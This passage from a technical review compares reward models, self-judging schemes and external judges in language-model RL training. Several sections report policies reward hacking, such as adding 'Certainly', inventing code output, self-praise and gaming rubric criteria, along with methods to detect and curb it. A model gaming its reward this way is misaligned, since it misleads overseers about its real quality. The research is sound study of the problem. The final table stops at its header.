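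If the reward model also wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly towards the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time, even though the faulty reward starts with lower variance. The proof assumes a simplified policy in which changing one answer's logit doesn't affect the others. If the excellent and mediocre answers are similar enough, learning one can help the policy learn the other.

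The same reasoning suggests that some ranking errors matter less than others. An answer that scores below the policy's average will usually lose probability, even if the reward model misranks it against other poor answers. Shang and colleagues therefore adjust accuracy to ignore errors where the wrongly favoured answer still scores below that average. They trained four policies with 13 reward models each, and the adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains much less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

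This makes it hard to choose a reward model without trying it on the policy it will train. It also weakens any argument that a judge will train a better policy just because it is more accurate, at least for short training runs.

### Longer training and best-of-N selection

An inaccurate reward that teaches faster at first can fall behind if training continues. In the three-answer example, the flawed reward moves the policy towards B, so the average true quality can't go much above 0.5. The ordered reward moves the policy towards C, so the average eventually approaches 1. By the time the average reaches 0.5 under the ordered reward, it has almost stopped rising under the flawed one.

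Razin and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Pythia. With the trained reward models, true quality levelled off sooner than with ArmoRM and could then fall as the policy began to exploit the models' errors. With the accurate rewards, the policy also reached a given level of true quality with a smaller KL divergence from its starting point. Developers often stop after a few epochs, so a reward model that teaches quickly has an advantage.

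Rankings of judges can also change late in training for other reasons. In one comparison by Raychev and colleagues, which judge looked better depended on when training stopped. A policy trained with a fine-tuned reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the final step. A policy trained with the same judge before fine-tuning never reached such a peak, but ended at 542.

Repeatedly comparing the reward with the truth on the policy's current answers can reveal such a decline. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) does this for a small Qwen policy, using an answer key to check all 25,600 answers in each run. Its reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy had not learned to inflate it. But the better reward only partly turned into a better policy, because on some groups of answers neither it nor the ordinary judge gave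 a usable signal.

In best-of-N selection, a reward model picks the best of $N$ answers and the policy's weights don't change. The distances between scores don't matter here, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. With 16 samples from the three-answer policy, there is about a 15% chance that at least one is C. The ordered reward picks C whenever it appears and otherwise almost always picks B, for an average quality of about 0.57. The flawed reward nearly always picks B, for an average of 0.5. The ordered reward is therefore better for selection, even though it was 20 times slower for training. This fits the finding that the Llama-based reward models chose well among Tulu's answers but trained Tulu poorly.

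## Training one model as both policy and judge

A frozen reward model can become less accurate as the policy changes. If one network served as both policy and judge, the judge would change with the policy and use the same features. The methods below train the network to judge as well as to answer, unlike the original self-rewarding loop, and differ mainly in how they correct its judgments.

### An early attempt to share weights

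*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a failed attempt at OpenAI to train a single network as both policy and reward model. The two were normally trained as separate networks, both starting from the same 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The shared network had one output layer for tokens and another for scores. The researchers hoped that training it to write answers would improve its scoring and keep the reward model strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it. Sharing would also have saved computation, since one pass would serve both tasks.

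Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to train one network as both policy and reward model, but couldn't get it to work. They attribute this to an imbalance in the data. The reward model had at most 60,000 labelled samples, while the policy had 2 million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one answer. Giving the two tasks equal numbers of examples would have meant repeating every labelled sample about 33 times, but they normally went through the labels only once because more passes risked overfitting. Without the repetition, it was hard to keep the network good at both tasks.

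HAF-RM, the joint scorer described earlier, avoids this obstacle by training both of its output layers on the same preference pairs, so neither task has more data than the other.

The same study also shows that retraining can keep a separate reward model current as the policy changes. In one summarisation task, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human labels on the policy's latest summaries and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. People preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on labels for the original model's summaries. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a positive tone, the updates made no difference. Labels collected during training can also be poor. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, apparently because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

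### How URPO combines the two tasks

In Unified Reward and Policy Optimization (URPO), Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid a separate scoring layer by having the model write its scores as text. They are a different team from the one that proposed SEAM. GRPO can then train judging like any other generation task. Each batch mixes three kinds of data.

For preference data, the model reads a question with several answers whose correct order is known, and writes a score for each. The reward is Kendall's tau, which measures how well the scores reproduce that order:

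$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $s_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$, and $g_i$ is its place in the trusted ranking, with higher values for better answers. Suppose the trusted ranking is A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the model scores them 8, 9, 5 and 5. Of the six pairs, the scores order four correctly, reverse one (A and B) and tie on one (C and D), so $\tau = (4-1)/6 = 0.5$. The model writes eight such evaluations of the same answers, and GRPO makes those with an above-average $\tau$ more likely.

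For mathematics and coding problems, a program checks the model's solution, so no judge is necessary.

For open-ended prompts, the model samples eight answers and scores them all in one judging prompt. GRPO uses these scores as rewards. URPO trains the model on its answers to these prompts but not on its judgments of them, so only the preference data train the judging directly.

The first 100 training steps leave out the open-ended prompts, so that the model learns to judge before its own scores start to count.

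### URPO against a separate judge

The main baseline is a policy trained with GRPO on the same reasoning problems and open-ended prompts, but its open-ended rewards come from a separate, frozen judge. That judge also writes its scores as text and was trained on the same preference datasets. The reasoning score is the average over six mathematics benchmarks, and GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval responses.

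| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate judge | AlpacaEval, URPO | Reasoning, separate judge | Reasoning, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 42.24 | 44.84 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after SFT | 39.38 | 42.36 | 31.64 | 31.83 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 36.77 | 39.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| OctoThinker 8B (from Llama 3.1) | 36.15 | 41.49 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

URPO led on AlpacaEval with all four starting models. Any one of the smaller gaps could be sampling error, but four in the same direction are less likely to be chance. Its lead on reasoning was large only for Qwen2.5 7B Base. URPO also needed a capable starting model. Reinforcement learning on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B was unstable and collapsed, so Lu and colleagues switched to OctoThinker, a version with extra training on reasoning data.

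They also report that URPO produced a better judge than the one it replaced, at 85.15 on RewardBench against 83.55. However, the 85.15 belongs to a model that never trained on its own scores. It comes from a set of runs on Qwen2.5 7B Base that varied the mixture of data:

| Preference : reasoning : open-ended | AlpacaEval | Reasoning | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 (main URPO run) | 44.84 | 35.66 | not reported |
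| 1:1:0 (no self-judged prompts) | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| 1:0:1 (no reasoning problems) | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| 0:1:1 (no preference data) | not reported | not reported | 62.39 |
| Separate judge and policy | 42.24 | 32.66 | 83.55 |

Self-judging accounts for little of the lead in reasoning. Without any self-judged prompts, the model still averaged 35.03, keeping 2.4 points of URPO's 3.0-point lead over the baseline with a separate judge. This makes sense because a program grades the mathematics in both set-ups. The more likely cause is that URPO's policy learned to compare answers by training on preference data, which the baseline's policy never saw.

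The self-judged prompts mattered much more for following instructions. Without them, the AlpacaEval score fell to 31.43, about ten points below the untrained base model. Training on the same kind of prompts with the separate judge brought the score to 42.24, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on which model does the judging. Self-judging may account for the remaining 2.6 points.

Even those 2.6 points have several possible causes, since the two set-ups differ in more than the judge's identity:

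- URPO's policy trains on preference data, and the baseline's policy does not.
- URPO's judge also learns from reasoning problems, while the separate judge learned only from preferences.
- URPO's judge keeps changing, and the separate judge is frozen.

Any of these could help without shared weights. Lu and colleagues suggest adding reasoning problems to the training of standalone reward models. An informative control would freeze the model that scored 85.15 and use it to judge a second policy, which would also train on the preference data. If URPO still did better, neither a more accurate judge nor extra data for the policy could explain its lead.

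When trained without preference data, the self-judge scored 62.39 on RewardBench, only about five points above the untrained base model's 57.22, which shows how much it depends on outside labels. URPO's preference labels come from people and other models, so the policy judges by a standard it learned from them. Lu and colleagues argue that this grounding is necessary because a model without it could exploit the weaknesses of its own judging. They don't report the policy's own performance in that run, which would have tested the argument more directly.

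### Separate models that change together

If URPO works because its judge keeps up with the policy, two separate models should get the same benefit when both of them change. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, tried this with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the policy and FsfairX-Llama3-RM, a public scorer with 8 billion parameters, as the reward model. Their method works as follows:

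1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs.
2. The old and new policies each answer a further set of prompts. Mutual-Taught treats the new policy's answer as the winner and the old policy's answer as the loser.
3. A filter drops a pair if the reward model strongly prefers the old answer.
4. The reward model trains on the remaining pairs, mixed with some pairs that it labelled itself in the earlier round.
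5. The updated reward model labels answers for the next round of DPO.

This needs no new human labels, but it depends on the new policy being better than the previous one. If the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, its new answers score higher without being better, and step 2 trains the reward model to prefer them. To limit this risk, training stops when the best new checkpoint wins fewer than 60% of comparisons with the previous policy. The same reward model is used to judge those comparisons, so the check is not independent. It did work in one test with four shorter rounds, where the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose to 44.9% and then fell to 40.3%, and the rule correctly identified the fourth round as the one to discard.

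Shi and colleagues compared Mutual-Taught with iterative DPO, which keeps the original reward model frozen, and with Meta-Rewarding, in which the policy judges itself:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 23.1% | 20.6% |
| Self-judge, three rounds | 37.5% | 27.9% |
| Frozen external scorer, three rounds | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Updated external scorer, two rounds | 54.1% | 38.4% |

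Both external scorers beat the self-judge by a wide margin. The accuracy view predicts this result if the external scorers ranked the policy's answers more accurately than the self-judge did, but Shi and colleagues didn't report the self-judge's accuracy. The self-judge also used a different rule for controlling length, and its policy was first trained on judgments written by GPT-4o.

The gap in results between the updated and frozen reward models is larger than the effect of updating alone. After one round, before the reward model had changed, Mutual-Taught scored 38.4% and iterative DPO 33.6%. Something else must have produced that lead, perhaps the way Mutual-Taught selects its checkpoints. In the second round, however, Mutual-Taught gained 15.7 points and iterative DPO 9.8, so the update may still have helped.

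Comparing versions of the same method gives better evidence. When the reward model was retrained only on pairs it had labelled itself, the policy's win rate was 6.3 points lower than with the full mixture, although the reward model's benchmark score hardly changed. The pairs from the old and new policies therefore seem to have helped in a way that the general benchmark did not measure.

Some of the improvement also carried over to a policy whose answers had not been used to update the reward model. Shi and colleagues used each version of the reward model to train Mistral 7B Instruct for a single round of DPO. The original version brought Mistral to 42.0%, the first update to 45.5% and the second to 46.8%. The reward model had probably become more accurate in general, because the updates used answers from Llama, and a closer fit to Llama can't explain Mistral's gain. The reward model's RewardBench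 average rose from 84.7 to 87.0, mostly because of better scores on reasoning.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every training step and uses a more reliable source of labels. The reward model scores the policy's solution for GRPO, given the mathematics problem and a reference answer. A rule-based program then picks a solution it has confirmed as correct, and an assistant model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model trains on the resulting pair.

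The program is useful here because the solutions it accepts are usually correct, even though it misses many correct ones. On one test set, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions, often because it couldn't parse their format. Cooper therefore uses the program only to choose correct examples and leaves the scoring to the reward model, which handles unusual formats better.

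The figures are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks. They are calculated from the individual scores because the average Hong and colleagues report for Qwen with the frozen reward model, 38.9, doesn't match the scores it averages.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
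| Rule-based program alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the frozen reward model, the training reward climbed almost to its maximum while the policy's accuracy collapsed, which is reward hacking. With Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5 and the policy's accuracy kept rising. Yet the updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed within half a point of 89.7%. The updates evidently corrected its scores on the answers the policy was currently writing, and the benchmark contained too few such answers for the correction to affect the result much.

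Cooper's reward model started from a Qwen mathematics model, while the policy was a Llama model. The updates prevented the collapse there too, so the judge didn't need to share the policy's weights or model family to keep up with it. The outside checking program probably mattered more. It did almost as well alone as Cooper did, so Hong and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the same success on tasks where no such program exists.

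Mutual-Taught and Cooper show that a judge can keep up with a policy without sharing its weights. Neither study includes a shared network trained on the same signals, and URPO's comparison does not include a separate judge that is updated during training. Whether sharing weights has any benefit beyond keeping the judge up to date is therefore untested.

### A self-judge with no outside signal

Self-Examining Reinforcement Learning (SERL; Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside labels. It trains Qwen3 8B on its own answers and judgments. The model writes four answers to a prompt and compares each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. To discourage long answers, a comparison counts only if the two answers' lengths are within about 20% of each other, and a shorter winner earns slightly more.

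The model is also rewarded for its judgments. The four answers are ranked by win rate, and each judgment gets +1 if it agrees with that ranking and −1 if it disagrees, so the model learns to judge consistently.

Whether consistency improves accuracy depends on how accurate the judge already is. If each comparison is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five comparisons is right about 84% of the time, and training towards the majority helps. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, and the same training makes the judge less accurate. In the question about the coat, if three out of four comparisons favour the clear but wrong answer, the one correct judgment receives a reward of −1 and becomes less likely.

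For Qwen3 8B, the method worked well. The results on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B before training | 52.37% |
| SERL | 59.90% |
| SERL without the reward for consistent judging | 54.50% |
| SERL without the reward for answers | 51.47% |
| SERL without swapping the order of answers | 54.01% |

Rewarding consistent judgments added 5.4 points, and controlling for position mattered about as much. Without swaps in answer order, the judge came to favour the second answer. The smaller Qwen3 1.7B gained only 2.8 points, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that larger models tend to have more to gain from their own judgments.

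During training, the average reward for judging rose from 0.45 to about 0.6, which means about 80% of the judgments agreed with the overall order. Ou and colleagues call this 80% accuracy in terms of consistency, but it doesn't measure agreement with people or with any other standard. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries and stories to the original model's, which is better, though indirect, evidence that the judge remained useful.

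SERL also outperformed versions of Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding, which reached 51.29% and 54.73%. Ou and colleagues had removed the human seed data from both methods to exclude outside signals, but this also removed the examples those methods normally use to learn to judge. SERL's gain shows that a self-judge can help, but because no run used an external judge, the comparison does not show whether a stronger judge would help more.

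The different starting models may explain why this result seems to conflict with URPO's run without preference data, in which the judge remained poor. URPO started from a purely pretrained model, while SERL started from Qwen3 8B, which had already been through post-training. The SERL stage itself used no outside signal, but it could draw on preferences the model had absorbed earlier.

### Self-critique in a production model

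*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the large Chinese developer Moonshot AI on its open trillion-parameter model, describes a reward of this kind, a "self-critique rubric reward" for tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to judge through supervised fine-tuning on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it writes several answers as the "actor," then ranks them as the "critic" by comparing pairs against written rubrics. Some rubrics set out general values such as clarity, some forbid particular tricks for winning higher marks, and others, written by Moonshot's staff, cover specific kinds of instruction.

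Moonshot continues to update the critic during training, using the policy's latest answers to tasks that have a checkable result. According to the announcement on Moonshot's Kimi website, this keeps improving the critic's accuracy on the current policy. The design resembles URPO in its use of preference data and Cooper in its use of checkable answers. Moonshot calls the arrangement self-judging, but its technical report also refers to a "critic model" with its own updates and doesn't make clear whether the actor and critic share weights throughout.

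The approach assumes that practice on checkable tasks also improves judgment on subjective ones. URPO's results give this some support, since a model trained on preferences and reasoning problems judged slightly better than one trained on preferences alone. But training on reasoning problems without preference data produced a weak judge, which suggests a limit. *Kimi K2* credits its overall method with improvements in creative writing and other areas, but its description of the method includes no run with a separate reward model in place of the critic.

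Moonshot also limits K2's self-critique to subjective tasks. Programs and unit tests score mathematics and code, and a separately trained judge looks for factual claims that the context doesn't support.

The technical report acknowledges that the rubrics may make the model sound more certain than it should, because they penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward direct, decisive answers. As with the earlier problem of guessing, the marking scheme is at fault, so a stronger external judge that applied it faithfully would encourage the same overconfidence.

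Less public information is available about other developers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 alongside Kimi K2 as systems that use rubric-like criteria, and notes that developers often document these practices only in part. DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model, which writes out its judgments, for tasks that are hard to verify. The survey's summary does not specify whether that model is the policy itself.

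## How judge accuracy limits reward hacking

A judge's mistakes matter more in training than on a benchmark. A benchmark counts each mistake once, but training makes the policy more likely to write whatever the judge overrates, so the same mistake recurs increasingly often. The case for a stronger external judge is that it overrates fewer responses.

### The part of the score that training amplifies

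Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the answer's true quality, $b$ is the judge's bias and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. For example, a judge is biased if it gives extra marks for a confident tone, and noisy if it gives the same answer a 3 on one reading and a 4 on the next.

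Noise that averages zero cancels over many samples, although it makes each update less reliable. Bias doesn't cancel, and the exact solution from the first section, $\pi \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, shows how it grows. Let $\lambda = 1/\beta$ measure how hard training pushes towards high scores. As $\lambda$ rises, the averages over the policy's answers to a prompt change at these rates:

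$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d\lambda} = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Cov}(q,b), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[b]}{d\lambda} = \mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Cov}(q,b)$$

The two rates add up to the variance of $q+b$, which is never negative, so the average score never falls, even when true quality does. True quality falls when $\mathrm{Cov}(q,b)$ is below $-\mathrm{Var}(q)$, which happens when the answers the judge overrates are bad enough compared with the rest. A bias that adds the same amount to every answer has no effect because its variance is zero.

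Suppose a policy writes a good answer (quality 1) 30% of the time, a poor answer (quality 0) 69% of the time, and a worthless answer with a flattering last line (quality 0) 1% of the time. The judge scores the good and poor answers correctly but gives the flattering one a score of 1.5.

| $\lambda$ | Good | Poor | Flattering | Average score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
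| 2 | 71% | 22% | 6% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 78% | 3% | 19% | 1.06 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 17% | 0% | 83% | 1.42 | 0.17 |

At first, the policy mostly replaces poor answers with good ones, and the judge's mistake has little effect. Later, the flattering answer comes to dominate, and quality collapses while the score keeps rising. Yet among the starting policy's answers, this judge correctly ranks 98.6% of the pairs that differ in quality. A judge that scored the flattering answer 0.5 would rank all of those pairs correctly, and the flattering answer would never exceed about 1% of the policy's answers. A small difference in accuracy at the start can therefore determine whether quality later collapses.

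### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

The type of error matters as much as the number. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. If a checker randomly accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$, the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. With error rates of 10% and 20%, the difference is 0.7, so right answers still earn more reward on average. Such errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final result when training time is limited or a KL penalty applies.

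Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested checker errors that a policy can learn to trigger. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, adding specific faults to a correct checker. When the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word, and its arithmetic improved for a while and then stalled. When the trigger was "python", the policy started writing Python-like code and inventing the output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% for this policy, compared with 85.6% under correct rewards.

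The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues saw a complete collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In another test, a checker that accepted numbers slightly above or below the correct one led only to a plateau, while a version that accepted them on just one side could cause a collapse, even though it made fewer errors. A more accurate judge therefore protects the policy only if it avoids the errors that the policy would learn to trigger.

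Wang and colleagues deliberately added a bias to a judge to observe a policy exploiting it. Qwen3.5-27B scored answers against a rubric, and a second judge built on the same model added 0.5 if it found a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B on the combined score in eight runs, four on instruction following and four on medical questions. In six of the runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478.

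They tracked the average difference between the combined score and the clean one,

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\big(r_{\mathrm{biased}}(t,i) - r_{\mathrm{clean}}(t,i)\big)$$

over the $N_t$ answers sampled at step $t$. Since the bonus is always 0 or 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that about a fifth of the answers contain the feature. Exploitation generally began earlier for features that had appeared more often in successful answers during the first 60 steps. The covariance term above predicts this, because rewarding good answers then also rewards the feature.

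Exploiting the bonus also made the policy worse at the task. In the medical run with a bonus for self-praise, the policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, fell from 42.8 to 36.1. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4.

### Four reward models of similar size

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether more accurate reward models train better policies. They cleaned Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data by relabeling the pairs with GPT-4 and removing toxic, ambiguous, empty and duplicate ones. They then ran PPO on Alpaca-7B with four public reward models of about 7 billion parameters, using the same training settings for each. People and GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

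| Reward model | Accuracy on cleaned pairs | People: win / tie / lose | GPT-4: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46% | 51 / 24 / 25 | 56 / 11 / 33 |
| Ziya-7B | 70% | 58 / 20 / 22 | 62 / 8 / 30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72% | 80 / 12 / 8 | 78 / 0 / 22 |
| Starling-7B | 78% | 80 / 18 / 2 | 79 / 5 / 16 |

The more accurate reward models produced better results, but the gains weren't proportional to the differences in accuracy. Pythia was only two points more accurate than Ziya but won far more often, while Starling was six points more accurate than Pythia and mainly reduced the losses. The reward models also differed in their base models and training data, which may partly explain the mismatch. Shared lineage with the policy is unlikely to explain it, since Ziya and the Alpaca policy both descend from Meta's LLaMA and Pythia doesn't.

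A third evaluation used the reward model Starling-34B, which may have favoured the policy trained with the smaller Starling model. It preferred that policy overall but preferred the Pythia-trained policy on helpfulness.

During training, the policy with the best final result had the lowest average reward, and the one with the worst result had the highest. Liu and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models caused this mismatch. However, reward models use different scales, so their raw scores would not be comparable even if all were accurate. Liu and colleagues also warn that a policy can over-optimise even a good reward model.

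### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt has a rubric of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weight of the criteria the judge marks as met, divided by the total weight. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, with the same prompts and settings.

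A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the trusted standard. On the starting policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both domains. Agreement with the panel is close to this report's definition of "stronger", but it is measured on individual criteria rather than whole answers. The panel is only a substitute for experts, but on other answers its members matched experts' verdicts about as well as experts match one another.

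To measure hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart on 300 test prompts. Let $N_{i,k}^{(t)} = 1$ if the training judge credits criterion $k$ of prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint. Let $U_{i,k}^{(t)} = 1$ if all three panel members reject that criterion. With criterion weights $w_{i,k}$, the exploitation rate is

$$\mathrm{ExploitationRate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}^{(t)}\, U_{i,k}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}^{(t)}}$$

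If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%. A criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count as rejected, which makes the measure conservative.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

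By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the newly credited weight was undeserved. For larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, this share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave these policies higher scores.

The exploitation rate can rise for two reasons: the policy earns more undeserved credit, or it stops making real progress. It can also include noise, because a verdict that happens to flip between checkpoints counts as a new credit. HealthBench provides a separate check on whether the policy itself got worse. GPT-4.1 graded each medical checkpoint on 1,000 of its conversations:

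| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

For the first 200 steps, the weaker judge was almost as useful as the stronger one. The policy trained with the weaker judge then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the other policy kept improving until step 350 and stayed near its peak. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a 25% loss, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19%.) This matches the decomposition's prediction that a judge's errors matter little early in training and more later.

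Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge had failed in each of 53,447 undeserved credits, then grouped the descriptions into three types:

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, the criterion asks for a dose and a duration, and the answer gives only the dose.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported, such as a warning about a drug that the reader would have to infer.
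- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a match on the general topic in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The stronger judge seems to have had the same weaknesses but erred less often. Since OpenAI made both judges, this similarity may not extend to judges from other developers.

Other training runs also suggest that judge accuracy matters, but a large gain in accuracy doesn't always improve the policy much. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with at most 81% accuracy made the policy worse, and judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. In another, a checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based one improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

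### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

GPT-4o-mini's scores rose almost until the end of training, so they didn't reveal that its policy had stopped improving. The panel could detect the problem, but three frontier models would have to grade every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, a check that needs only the policy.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view. The policy's average log-probability per token for an answer $o$ is $\ell^{\mathrm{cond}}(o)$ when the rubric is in the prompt and $\ell^{\mathrm{prompt}}(o)$ when it isn't. The gap is the average difference over all $M$ answers:

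$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{o}\big[\ell^{\mathrm{prompt}}(o) - \ell^{\mathrm{cond}}(o)\big]$$

If an answer's average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the answer contributes a gap of −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write when following it.

Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the medical runs with the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's best value would have lost at most 0.13% of the peak panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's highest score.

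A policy's own probabilities can therefore contain information about its progress that a weak external judge misses. This gives some support to using internal signals, but only for monitoring. Mahmoud and colleagues never trained a policy to close the gap, and a policy trained to do so might close it without improving its answers.

### What the comparison says about self-judging

Neither training judge was the policy or belonged to its model family. The experiment therefore compares a weaker external judge with a stronger one, and does not directly test whether a policy should judge itself. It shows that a more accurate judge can delay or prevent a decline even when it comes from a different model family than the policy. A self-judge with 92% agreement might have done just as well. Each condition also had only one run.

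When choosing their training judges, Mahmoud and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger and newer model from the same Qwen family as the policy. On the policy's medical answers, it agreed with the panel on only 61.9% of criteria, wrongly credited 37.1%, and wrongly rejected 1.0%. On science, it wrongly credited 31.0%.

This is evidence against the idea that a judge from the policy's family will assess the policy's answers accurately. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it on answers from other model families, so the result doesn't show whether the family connection made the judge lenient. The result also doesn't show how well Qwen2.5-7B would judge its own answers.

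It also doesn't show how a policy trained with this judge would have turned out, because Mahmoud and colleagues never trained one. If the judge wrongly credits a criterion for every answer in a group, the error cancels under GRPO. Such a judge would give a weak signal but not necessarily a harmful one.

### The gap between a cheap judge and a better one

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw a similar decline with newer policies. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to prompts from other datasets.

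For the 8-billion-parameter policy on difficult HealthBench prompts, GPT-4o-mini's score and the gold score both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the gold score had fallen, GPT-4o-mini's score had reached 72%, and the gap between them had widened from 29 to 44 points. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were cases where it credited criteria that Claude rejected. At step 600, these cases made up 41.5% of all criteria on HealthBench and 43.4% on ResearchQA, while the opposite error never exceeded 3.1%.

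The widening gap between the two judges' scores is better evidence of hacking than the gap's size at any one time, unless Claude's own errors also changed as the policy did. A judge that was only lenient would have scored responses a constant amount above the gold judge, so one score could not have fallen while the other rose.

Yang and colleagues reduced the hacking without replacing the judge. Their method, rubric dropout, ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion always earns a reward. All the answers to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, dropping about half the criteria had these effects, averaged over steps 400 to 600:

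| Test prompts | Gold score, full rubric | Gold score, dropout | Gap, full rubric | Gap, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
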